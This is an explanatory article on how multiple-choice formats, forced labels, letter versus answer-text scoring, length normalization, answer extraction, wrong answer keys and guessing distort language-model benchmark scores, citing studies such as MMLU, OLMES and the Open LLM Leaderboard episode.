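# How multiple-choice formats and forced labels distort measurements of language models

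## How a multiple-choice score is produced

A language model is a program that continues text. Many of the figures that researchers and companies publish about these models come from multiple-choice tests. For each question, the model must choose exactly one answer from a fixed set. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced the best-known of these tests, MMLU, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects across the humanities, social sciences and hard sciences. Some tests that don't look like exams work the same way. A classification test may require the model to file each message under one of six headings, and a safety test may accept only "safe" or "unsafe".

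The resulting percentage depends on both what the model knows and the form of the test, which consists of the answer letters, the other answer options, the instruction about how to reply, and the rule for scoring the reply. A format effect is a change in score caused by changing the form of the test but not the content of the question.

Multiple choice is popular because a short program can mark thousands of answers at almost no cost, and anyone who has sat an exam can understand the result. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) from leading conferences and found that 40.0% used multiple choice at least in part and 18.5% used nothing else. The usual rule, one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, goes back to school testing in the 1910s. According to *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), people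 who test models still use it because it is simple, despite old complaints that it rewards guessing.

### From the question to the mark

Suppose a test contains the question, or stem, "Which planet in the Solar System has the shortest day?" The test's author writes four options: Venus, Jupiter, Mars and Saturn. Jupiter is correct, since it rotates in just under ten hours and Saturn, the next fastest, takes about ten and a half. The answer key records Jupiter as the correct option, and the other three are called distractors. A program then assigns the options arbitrary letters, in this case A for Venus, B for Jupiter, C for Mars and D for Saturn.

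The program next adds an answer scaffold, the part of the prompt that specifies how the model should reply. This may be just the word "Answer:" on the last line. Many testers also put solved questions, called few-shot examples, before the question to show the model the pattern to follow. MMLU sets aside five per subject for this.

How well the solved examples get a model to answer with a letter depends on its training. A base model has learned only to continue text, and after five solved questions that each end in a letter, a sixth letter is the obvious continuation. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests, and it may well answer in a sentence. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) tested many models with one standard prompt. Claude 3 replied to the few-shot prompt in complete sentences, so they had to add "Answer with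 only a single letter."

The model reads the prompt as a string of tokens, each a short word or a piece of one. It then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that the token comes next. After "Answer:", a hypothetical model might give B a probability of 0.46, D 0.30, A 0.05 and C 0.04. The remaining 0.15 goes to tokens that are not option letters, such as "The" or "Jupiter".

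The readout is the rule that turns these probabilities into an answer. One readout compares only the probabilities of the four letters and records the most likely one, B. Another lets the model write a reply and searches the text for a letter. If the model draws its next token at random according to the probabilities, as chatbots usually do, the reply will open with B in 46% of runs and with D in 30%. In some runs the model will write "The answer is Jupiter", and a program that searches only for a letter may find none. The original MMLU code used the probabilities, while Mai and Liang used the text because several companies' interfaces no longer returned probabilities.

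Testers can also ask for a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning and gives the letter at the end of a long reply. Google's Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% on MMLU with five examples and 90.04% with a method built on chain of thought. Mai and Liang objected that Google had compared the higher figure with GPT-4's ordinary five-example score. The six-point gap should not be attributed entirely to format, because written reasoning can help a model solve a question it would otherwise miss, which changes what the model can do under those conditions.

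Finally, the program compares the recorded letter with the key and records a 1 for a match or a 0 otherwise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* contains a grid of these digits for 71 models and 13,868 questions. A model's score is the average of its row. When B is correct, a model that gave it a probability of 0.46 gets the same 1 as a model that gave it 0.99. A model that wrongly chooses Saturn gets a 0, and a model that correctly writes "Jupiter" but leaves out the letter may also get a 0.

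### Random and systematic error

Measurement error is the difference between the score and the ability that the test aims to measure. It has two parts:

score = ability + systematic error + random error

Here "ability" means the score the model would get on an ideal test, where the score depends only on the ability being measured.

Random error can raise or lower a score. It comes from which questions happened to be included in the test and, if the model samples its replies, from random variation between runs. It shrinks as the number of questions grows. For a model that scores 70% on a test of n questions, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), which is about 4.6 percentage points for 100 questions and about 0.4 points for the 14,079 questions in MMLU's test set.

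Systematic error shifts a score in the same direction every time. If a readout fails to recognize three correct replies in every hundred questions, the model loses three percentage points whether the test has 100 questions or 14,079. Adding questions makes the score more precise but doesn't remove the error. Most format effects behave this way as long as the tester keeps to one format. The tester can average some of them out by varying the format, for instance by shuffling the options.

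Both kinds of error appear in published results. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to succeed on every repeated run and on closely related variants of the same task, their average fell to 85.8%. Part of that drop comes from chance differences between runs and part from the variants, but the combined figure doesn't separate them. Mai and Liang's rerun of MMLU shows systematic error, with scores as much as 5 points away from the developers' own figures. Luck in the choice of questions can't explain the gap, because the questions were the same.

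Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even these methods usually account only for random error. An ordinary error bar on a multiple-choice score doesn't show how the score would change with a different scaffold or readout.

### What guessing adds to a score

A model that has no idea of the answer still gets some marks. Let k be the share of questions whose answer the model knows and m the number of options. The model gets all of the known questions right, and on the remaining share, 1 − k, a blind guess is right one time in m:

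score = k + (1 − k)/m

Solving for k gives k = (m × score − 1)/(m − 1). With four options, a score of 70% gives k = (2.8 − 1)/3, or 60%. Out of 100 questions, the model could work out the answer to 60 and guessed on the other 40, getting 10 of those right by luck. The formula doesn't require random guesses. A model that answers B whenever it can't work out the answer also gets a quarter of those questions right, provided their correct answers are spread evenly over the letters.

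Some benchmarks apply the correction as a matter of course. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand works of art in sound and video, has questions with different numbers of options, and it reports (score − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m) to make them comparable. That is the formula above, rearranged. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of microeconomic reasoning, takes off 1/(m − 1) of a point for each wrong answer, which comes to the same thing: 70 − 30/3 = 60. (If the prompt announces such a penalty and lets the model leave a question blank, it also changes how the model answers.)

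The weak point is the assumption that a model either knows the answer or knows nothing. Take a model that has never learned which planet has the shortest day but has learned that the gas giants spin fast. It can strike out Venus and Mars and toss a coin between Jupiter and Saturn. If it can always rule out two distractors like this, the guess is one in two, the equation becomes 0.70 = k + (1 − k)/2, and k drops to 40%. The share of answers that a model actually knows, for a few scores on a four-option test, comes out as follows:

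| Score | Blind guess among four | One distractor ruled out | Two distractors ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 25% | 0% |
| 70% | 60% | 55% | 40% |
| 90% | 87% | 85% | 80% |

The formula can also err in the other direction. Good test writers choose distractors that match common mistakes, and a model that has learned one of these mistakes will pick the matching distractor more often than chance. If it picked such a distractor on every question whose answer it hadn't learned, a score of 70% would mean that it had learned 70% of the answers. So without further evidence, a score of 70% could come from a model that has learned 40%, 60% or 70% of the answers.

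Whether ruling out distractors should count as knowledge depends on what the test is for. A model may discard an option because it knows some astronomy, such as that gas giants spin fast, or because of a clue in how the options are written, in which case the mark reflects little knowledge of planets. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model gains by elimination. The tester pools the options of several questions, so that five four-option questions yield 20 candidates and the chance of guessing any one answer correctly falls from one in four to one in twenty. A model that recognizes the right answer will still find it in the pool, as long as no option from another question also fits, but one that chose it as the least implausible of four may now prefer something else. The paper calls the resulting drop in accuracy the "elimination credit".

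Repeating a question is another way to expose guesses. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a random guesser facing five options has a 0.0000001 probability of answering the same question correctly ten times out of ten. That figure assumes independent guesses, but a readout that always takes the most probable letter will return the same lucky guess ten times from the same prompt. Reordering the options between runs helps only if the guess was tied to a letter rather than to the option text.

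### Wrong answer keys

Even if every earlier step works, a model can get a 0 for a correct answer because the key is wrong. Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for such cases in MMLU in a preprint of December 1, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions and picked out the 69 on which all twelve gave the same answer and it differed from the key. They settled 63 of these disputes. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. One of the disputed questions asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The key's answer is that both fall, but all twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same.

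A wrong answer key is an error in the test's content, so a correct answer would still be marked wrong if the tester removed the options and let the model answer in its own words. Tests that ask for a final result have the same problem. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists recheck problems with verifiable final answers. After they corrected reference solutions and repaired or dropped flawed questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on one set rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Wrong reference answers don't account for all of that rise, since some of it came from grading errors and ambiguous questions.

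Unanimous disagreement with the key is a strong sign of a bad key, but it misses most bad keys. Yue and Vance's questions included 85 whose keys an earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected, and all twelve models disagreed with the original key on only 34 of them. Agreement among models also proves nothing by itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, independent random errors would match only a third of the time.

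Adding the 29 new errors to the 85 known ones gives at least 114 bad keys in 5,406 questions, or about 2%. Bad keys lower the scores of better models more. With 2% of keys wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time loses nearly two points, while a model that is right 60% of the time loses about one, because it has fewer correct answers to lose and sometimes matches a wrong key by chance. Rankings may change little. In *From Small to Large* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the keys of 612 questions from four medical benchmarks without showing it any model's answers. Dropping the 125 questions with confirmed flags raised the scores of all twelve tested models by two to three points and changed the order of only two models, which had been tied. The auditor is also a language model and may share the tested models' mistakes. The researchers released the flagged questions for clinicians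 to review.

Content problems and format problems are not always easy to separate. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the study behind MMLU-Redux, distinguishes wrong answer keys from unclear questions and unclear options. An item with two defensible options is partly a format problem, since a free answer could have explained the choice. Stanford AI Lab lists grading faults as a further type of error, such as a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". In that example the question and key are sound, and the error is in how the answer is read.

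## Scoring letters and scoring answer texts

A tester who can see a model's probabilities has two common ways to turn them into an answer. In letter scoring, as in the planet example above, the tester shows the model the options and takes the most probable letter. In answer-text scoring, or cloze scoring, the tester leaves the options out of the prompt, computes how probable each option's text is as a continuation of the stem, and takes the most probable one. The same model can score very differently under the two methods. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested Falcon-7B, an open base model, on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. It got 25.3% with letter scoring, about what random guessing would give, and 80.6% with answer-text scoring.

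### One question scored both ways

The question about the shortest day has one-word options, so it can't show the effect of answer length. A better example is "Why does Jupiter bulge at its equator?", with the options "Tides" (A), "It spins very fast" (B, the correct answer), "Solar wind" (C) and "Its strong magnetic field" (D).

Letter scoring uses the same kind of prompt as the planet question, and its readout is:

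answer = the letter L among A, B, C and D with the highest P(L | stem, options)

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.22, B 0.41, C 0.07 and D 0.15. The program records B. The four probabilities add up to 0.85. This sum is called the option mass, the share of next-token probability that falls on the permitted answers.

For answer-text scoring, the prompt contains only the stem and "Answer:". The program appends each option text in turn and reads off the probability of every token in it, given all the text before that token. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole option text. In practice, programs add logarithms, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately:

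raw score = log P(t₁ | stem) + log P(t₂ | stem, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | stem, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

If the four tokens of "It spins very fast" have probabilities of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, their product is 0.012, and the option's score is the natural logarithm of that product, −4.42. "Tides" is a single token with a probability of 0.05, so its score is −3.00. The program picks the option whose score is closest to zero, so it records the wrong answer, "Tides". Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so the raw score favors short options.

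Length normalization divides the raw score by the number of tokens, n. This changes the winner:

| Option text | Tokens | Probability | Raw score | Score per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tides | 1 | 0.050 | **−3.00** | −3.00 |
| It spins very fast | 4 | 0.012 | −4.42 | **−1.11** |
| Solar wind | 2 | 0.006 | −5.12 | −2.56 |
| Its strong magnetic field | 4 | 0.003 | −5.81 | −1.45 |

Dividing by the number of tokens can also favor long options too much. If option D were instead "The pull of its four largest moons", with seven tokens and a total probability of 0.001, its raw score would be −6.91, the worst of the four, but its score per token would be −0.99, the best. The word "moons" is almost certain after "The pull of its four largest", and such predictable words raise the average without making the option a more plausible answer.

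Dividing an answer's score by its length can raise or lower accuracy on real tests. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, scored the largest GPT-3 model with and without this division. It raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the model must pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on ARC-Easy.

Some programs divide by the number of characters instead, which can have odd results. The BoolQ test has only two answers, "yes" and "no", each a single token. "Yes" has one more character, so dividing by characters brings its score closer to zero. In Gu and colleagues' tests, this raised the BoolQ score of Pythia-1B, a small base model, from 56.6% to 61.1%, although the model's probabilities were the same in both cases.

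### When one answer has several wordings

Wording, like length, can distort answer-text scores. Different wordings of one answer split its probability, and the test counts only one of them, a problem Holtzman and colleagues call surface form competition. In their example, a person who wants to submerge himself in water must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model that understands the question may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and gets little of what remains, so "puddle" can score higher. They also report that GPT-3 preferred "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but preferred "Canada" once the correct option read "U.S. of A."

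Their remedy is to ask how much the question raises the probability of each option:

adjusted score = log [P(option text | stem) / P(option text | a short prompt without the question)]

In the Jupiter example, suppose "Tides" has a probability of 0.005 after a bare "Answer:" and "It spins very fast" has 0.0001. If the question makes "Tides" 10 times as likely and "It spins very fast" 120 times as likely, the correct option scores higher even though it is longer. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, the adjustment raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. Across the 15 base models that Gu and colleagues compared, it raised average accuracy on OpenBookQA from 33.0% to 54.1% but lowered it from 76.8% to 64.1% on PIQA, which asks for the better of two ways to do a practical task.

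A higher score after the adjustment doesn't show that competition between wordings had caused the errors. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when it could have. Even if all the probability outside the options belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, the winner would stay ahead as long as

1 − (total probability of the options) < P(winner) − P(runner-up)

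With the letter probabilities above, the probability outside the options (0.15) is smaller than the gap between B and A (0.19), so competition can't have changed the answer. With answer texts, the four options together have a probability of only 0.071. The remaining 0.929 is much larger than the gap of 0.038, so synonyms could easily have decided the result.

Wiegreffe and colleagues then tested six models on three benchmarks. Once the prompt listed the options with letters and included one solved example, every model put nearly all its probability on the permitted answers. For instruction-tuned models given two examples, competition between wordings could have affected at most 5% of answers. But two base models, OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3, were most accurate when the prompt left the options out, even though they then put the least probability on the permitted answers. Competition therefore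 occurred, but it could not be the main reason for those two models' low scores with letters.

### Tying a letter to its text

With letter scoring, the length and wording of the options don't directly affect how the score is calculated. The model can also compare the options, which it needs to do for a stem such as "Which of the following…" or an option such as "none of the above". Letter scoring also takes less computation, since one pass through the model gives the probabilities of all the letters, while answer-text scoring needs a pass for each option.

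But scoring letters adds a step. According to *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), the model must predict the correct phrase and then map it to its letter. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) named this ability symbol binding and gave an example of GPT-3 failing at it. When the options were "Pizza", "Lollipop" and "French beans", GPT-3 chose A, for pizza. When they swapped pizza and French beans, it still chose A, which now stood for French beans.

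To measure binding, Robinson and colleagues put each question's options in every possible order and calculated the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequent option text. Four options have 24 possible orders, so a model that chooses the same text in 18 of them has 75% agreement. A model that always answers A has 25%. On 100 OpenBookQA questions, GPT-2 and two other models were close to 25%. Codex, which is GPT-3 trained further on program code, and the larger InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions, had about twice the agreement of GPT-3. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean poor binding, though, since a model that doesn't know the answer may default to one letter.

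The accuracy results fit the explanation. With five solved examples on OpenBookQA, GPT-3 scored 41.4% with letters and 57.4% with the best version of answer-text scoring. InstructGPT scored 77.4% with letters and 58.4% with texts, and Codex scored 83.0% and 65.6%. Across 20 datasets, Codex did better with letters on all but four, by an average of 9.7 points. Robinson and colleagues concluded that answer-text scoring, then the usual method, had led researchers to underestimate what models could do.

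Gu and colleagues later tracked how OLMo-7B-0424 learned to bind letters to answers during training. On MMLU, its letter score stayed at chance (25%) until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its answer-text score was already above chance. The letter score then rose well past the answer-text score. A letter score near chance early in training is therefore a poor measure of what a model has learned.

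Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, found that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions still depended on how the options were presented, mainly because of weak binding between options and letters. Training them on the option texts as well as the letters reduced the effect. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats answering as a two-stage computation in which the model chooses an option and then binds it to a letter. Earlier studies it reviews suggest that some parts of the network gather information from the correct option's text, while others promote a letter based on its position in the list.

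### The Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023

In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its MMLU score for LLaMA-65B, then the largest model in Meta's LLaMA family, was far below the score in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the code used to run the test. Three programs were in use, and each turned the model's output into an answer differently.

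MMLU's original program compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM, a suite of tests from Stanford, had the model generate a reply and gave a point only if the reply was the correct letter. The Harness, a program by the nonprofit EleutherAI which the leaderboard used, combined letter scoring with answer-text scoring. It listed the options in the prompt and computed the probability of each letter together with its option text, such as "A. It damaged support for…".

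| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with the original program and by 6.6 with HELM, but lost by 3.9 with the Harness. LLaMA-30B also dropped behind Falcon-40B under the Harness. But the Harness raised the scores of two models at the bottom of the table from near chance to about a third of the questions right.

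The large gaps between the hybrid and letter scoring suggest that the models were far from certain to copy the option text after writing its letter. If copying had been certain, the text would have added nothing to the comparison, and the two methods would have given the same results. The prompts also differed slightly, because the Harness left out the line naming the subject, so the scoring method may not explain the whole gap. EleutherAI's contributors soon changed the Harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face began to recompute its leaderboard.

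### Which method suits which test

The leaderboard episode concerned a single benchmark. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the two pure methods on eight, using 22 open models from the Qwen 3, Llama and Mistral families with between 0.6 and 24 billion parameters. They divided the answer-text scores by the number of tokens. Without solved examples, the average accuracies in percent were:

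| Benchmark | Letter scoring | Answer-text scoring | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 | +36.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 | +29.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 | +29.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 89.1 | 62.6 | +26.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 | +23.5 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 | −7.5 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 | −36.4 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to the tasks. HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande require a natural continuation of a text, which is what language models are trained to produce. Many questions in the other five tasks make sense only if the prompt includes the options.

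Their results with solved examples complicate this account. Averaged over the 22 models, their figures with five examples put letter scoring about 18 points ahead on MMLU, not much less than without examples. On HellaSwag its deficit shrinks from 36 points to about 7, and letters give the higher score for eight of the models. With a single example, Qwen3-14B's letter score rose from 26.9% to 87.0%, while its answer-text score stayed at about 76%. One example can't have taught the model enough common sense to gain 60 points, so it must mostly have made clear what kind of reply the prompt called for. Much of the apparent advantage of answer-text scoring therefore came from models failing to follow an unfamiliar prompt.

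Examples also help answer-text scoring. On CommonsenseQA, five examples raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 31.1% to 72.5%, though letter scoring still gave 85.7%. But examples lowered Llama-3.2-1B's letter score on MMLU from 42.3% to 33.4%.

Lee and colleagues also trained a small, separate language model to choose between scoring letters and scoring answer texts for each question. One version learned from human rules about grammar, such as using answer texts when an option completes the sentence. Its choices lowered scores by an average of 17.0 points on OpenBookQA and 7.9 on MMLU, compared with using the better method for the whole benchmark. Another version learned from training questions on which one method had succeeded and the other had failed or been less confident. Its choices raised scores by 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA, but lowered them by 1.2 on MMLU.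 Lee and colleagues take the gains as evidence that fixed formats underestimate models.

That conclusion has a serious problem, because the classifier's input, as Lee and colleagues describe it, includes the index of the answer as well as the question and options. A classifier given the correct answer can raise a score without revealing any ability in the model. If a model with letter scoring picks A for every HellaSwag question, the classifier can send the quarter of questions whose answer is A to letter scoring, where the model is always right, and the rest to answer-text scoring. Llama-3.2-1B got 25.1% on HellaSwag with letters and 62.7% with answer texts, so this routing would give it 25 + 0.75 × 62.7, or 72.0%. Lee and colleagues report 71.8%. On PIQA, which has two options, the same calculation gives 50 + 0.5 × 76.7, or 88.3%, and they report 88.4%.

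The close match doesn't prove that the classifier worked this way, but the gains aren't good evidence of hidden ability unless they still appear when the experiment is repeated without the answer index. This problem doesn't affect the comparison of the two methods on whole benchmarks, which doesn't depend on the classifier.

### Keeping the better of two scores

Under OLMES, the evaluation standard that Gu and colleagues proposed, testers run both methods on the whole benchmark, with the same five hand-picked examples for every model, and report the higher score. For answer texts, the standard fixes one kind of normalization per benchmark, so that testers can't try them all and report the highest score.

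The rule is a response to the fact that neither method works for both weak and strong models. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of the 15 models scored near chance with letters but above chance with answer texts. Llama3-70B scored 69.0% with answer texts and 93.7% with letters. Readers also can't safely compare published scores that come from different methods. The Open LLM Leaderboard used answer texts and reported ARC-Challenge scores of 59.4% for Llama2-13B and 60.2% for Llama3-8B, while Meta used letters and reported 67.6% and 78.6%.

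Taking the higher of two scores introduces an upward bias, because each score contains random error and the higher one tends to have the more favorable error. If both methods have the same true score and independent errors with standard error s, the higher score overstates the true score by s/√π on average, or about 0.56s. This could matter for Pythia-1B on BoolQ, which scored 56.8% with letters and 56.6% with answer texts on 1,000 questions. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so the expected bias is about 0.9 points. In practice it should be smaller, because both methods use the same questions and share some of their error. The bias nearly disappears when the two scores are far apart, as with Falcon-7B on ARC-Easy. It grows with the number of formats tried, and keeping the best of ten equally good, independent formats would overstate the score by about 2.4 points on a test with the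 same standard error.

Random error is therefore a minor objection to a rule with only two methods. A more serious objection is that the rule treats the lower score as mistaken. That is reasonable when the lower score is at chance, since a score of 80.6% by one method evidently reflects an ability that the other method failed to measure. It is less reasonable when both scores are well above chance, because a letter score can be too high, for instance when the visible options let the model eliminate distractors or when it has practiced the format.

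On CommonsenseQA, the scoring method changes which of two models ranks first. With letters, OLMo-7B-0424 got 85.8% and Llama3-70B, a model ten times its size, got 83.2%. With answer texts, OLMo-7B-0424 got 70.4% and Llama3-70B got 75.8%. OLMES keeps each model's higher score, whatever the reason for it, so it reports the letter scores and ranks the smaller model first. That ranking may be right, or the smaller model may have been trained on more questions of this kind, and these scores don't show which.

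The rule can also put scores from different methods side by side. On MMLU, OLMES gives StableLM2-1.6B 40.4%, scored by letters, and OLMo-7B 40.5%, scored by answer texts. When both models are scored by letters, StableLM2 leads by 12.1 points, and when both are scored by answer texts, OLMo leads by 3.4.

So the rule is a fair correction for a model that can't yet handle lettered options, but a poor basis for ranking models when the two methods rank them differently. The problem shrinks as models improve. For Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest of the 40 models in Gu and colleagues' extended comparison, letters gave the better score on all ten benchmarks. For weaker models, a tester can remove the bias caused by random error by choosing the method on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. The two methods can still rank models differently, and readers can see this only if the tester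 publishes both scores, as Gu and colleagues do for their 15 main models.

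## Scores read from the wrong part of the reply

Letter scoring records the most probable letter even when all the letters are improbable and the model is about to write something else. Suppose a model, asked about the shortest day, is about to write "Sure! The answer is B." It might give a probability of 0.97 to "Sure", 0.010 to C, 0.006 to A, 0.004 to B and 0.001 to D. The program records C, for Mars. The results don't distinguish this C from one that the model gave a probability of 0.97.

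### The first letter and the written answer

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two differ. They gave six instruction-tuned models MMLU questions and 414 survey questions on public issues, and compared the most probable opening letter with the answer in the written reply. For five of the models, the MMLU results were:

| Model | Questions on which the two differ | Accuracy by first letter | Accuracy by written answer |
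|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

For Llama 2 7B, the readouts disagreed on half the questions, but accuracy differed by only six points because some disagreements swapped one wrong answer for another and others canceled out. Such disagreements matter most in surveys, which have no right answers, so the choices themselves are the result. On the survey questions, Llama 2 7B's first letter differed from its written answer 66.2% of the time. Refusals accounted for many of these mismatches, but not all.

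Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for most of them but didn't remove it. Showing them a sample of the format could make the mismatch worse. When the sample ended in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's most probable first letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the single-letter instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

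A second study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found a larger gap in accuracy. Gemma 7B scored 30.2% on MMLU when graded by first letter and 50.8% when graded by written answer. It usually began by repeating "Answer:", so its chosen letter was the third token. Reading that token helped a little, but the written answers still changed less when the researchers added typos or reordered the options. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, but the first-letter method still gave it a score there. That score may reflect some knowledge, but a user would have seen only refusals.

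A reply can begin with an option letter without choosing that option. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, give the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token, "A", is an article. They also found that for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the most probable first token in the whole vocabulary was an option letter on 9.5% of questions.

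Their remedy is prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. After "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", the share of questions with a letter on top rose to 99.3%. Gemma 2 9B's MMLU score based on the first letter rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. Prefilling worked less well for Phi-4, whose share on MMLU rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%.

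A model can score well even when all the answer letters are improbable. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's top token without prefilling was a letter only 2.4% of the time, but the most probable of the letters was correct on 97.1% of questions.

### Finding the answer in the text

Reading the written reply avoids these problems but creates new ones, because a program has to find the answer in it. The simplest rule is to take the first character. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) used this rule on five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each answering 500 ARC-Challenge questions. Accuracy averaged 79.6% over four prompts that didn't ask for reasoning. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, it fell to 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because replies began with words such as "The" or "Let" instead of an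 answer letter.

Karmakar and Chatterjee then rescored the same replies, changing only how they extracted the answer. Searching for phrases such as "the correct answer is" brought the average score to 75.5%. Adding "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and having the model pick one of the four letters brought it to 80.8%.

Most extraction errors are too small to push a score below chance, which makes them harder to notice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) studied extraction errors in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used four prompts: the plain question, a request for reasoning, an instruction to reply with "Answer:" and a letter, and five solved examples. Four people read 1,000 replies to questions from MMLU-Redux, 250 for each prompt, and recorded which option each reply chose, if any.

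The researchers compared these human readings with three automatic readouts: the most probable first letter, a list of 18 search patterns, and xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 100 is perfect.

| Readout | Plain question | Reasoning | Fixed format | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable first letter | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
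| Search patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder (8 billion parameters) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

The method used to extract answers changed how much reasoning seemed to help. Across all of MMLU-Redux, the search patterns found no answer in 8.2% of replies with reasoning and 0.6% of fixed-format replies. Scored by the patterns, the models averaged 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% with the fixed format, so reasoning seemed not to help. Scored by xFinder, they averaged 60.3% with reasoning and 58.0% with the fixed format. The difference between the two scoring methods also varied by model. With reasoning, Llama 2 7B scored six points lower with the patterns than with xFinder, while Qwen2.5 7B scored less than one point lower.

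xFinder makes the opposite kind of error and finds answers that aren't there. One reply argued that most Venus figurines come from Europe, then ended with "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers recorded no valid answer for such contradictions. When Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies of this kind, xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them as invalid. They also gave it text that listed the options and stated that one was correct without naming it. It returned a letter for 58.9% of the MMLU-Redux questions, and 68.2% of those letters were right. It was evidently answering some of the questions itself, which would give the tested model credit for the extractor's knowledge.

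A program also needs a rule for replies in which it finds no answer. The code for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, falls back on the last standalone capital letter from A to J in the reply, according to *ABCD* (2026). A reply that ends "I am not sure" would therefore count as choosing option I, because the code would match the pronoun. In *ABCD*'s tests, most models stated their answer in the requested form in over 95% of replies, so the fallback was rarely needed.

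Extraction failures vary widely between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, search patterns failed on 47.4% of replies from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 1.3% of those from Gemma 3 27B. Extraction still fails on some replies from newer models. In an audit of 14,400 replies per model, *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) reports that a rule-based program found no answer in 6.0% of replies from Gemma 4 31B and 4.7% of those from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

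### A forecast scored while the model answers another question

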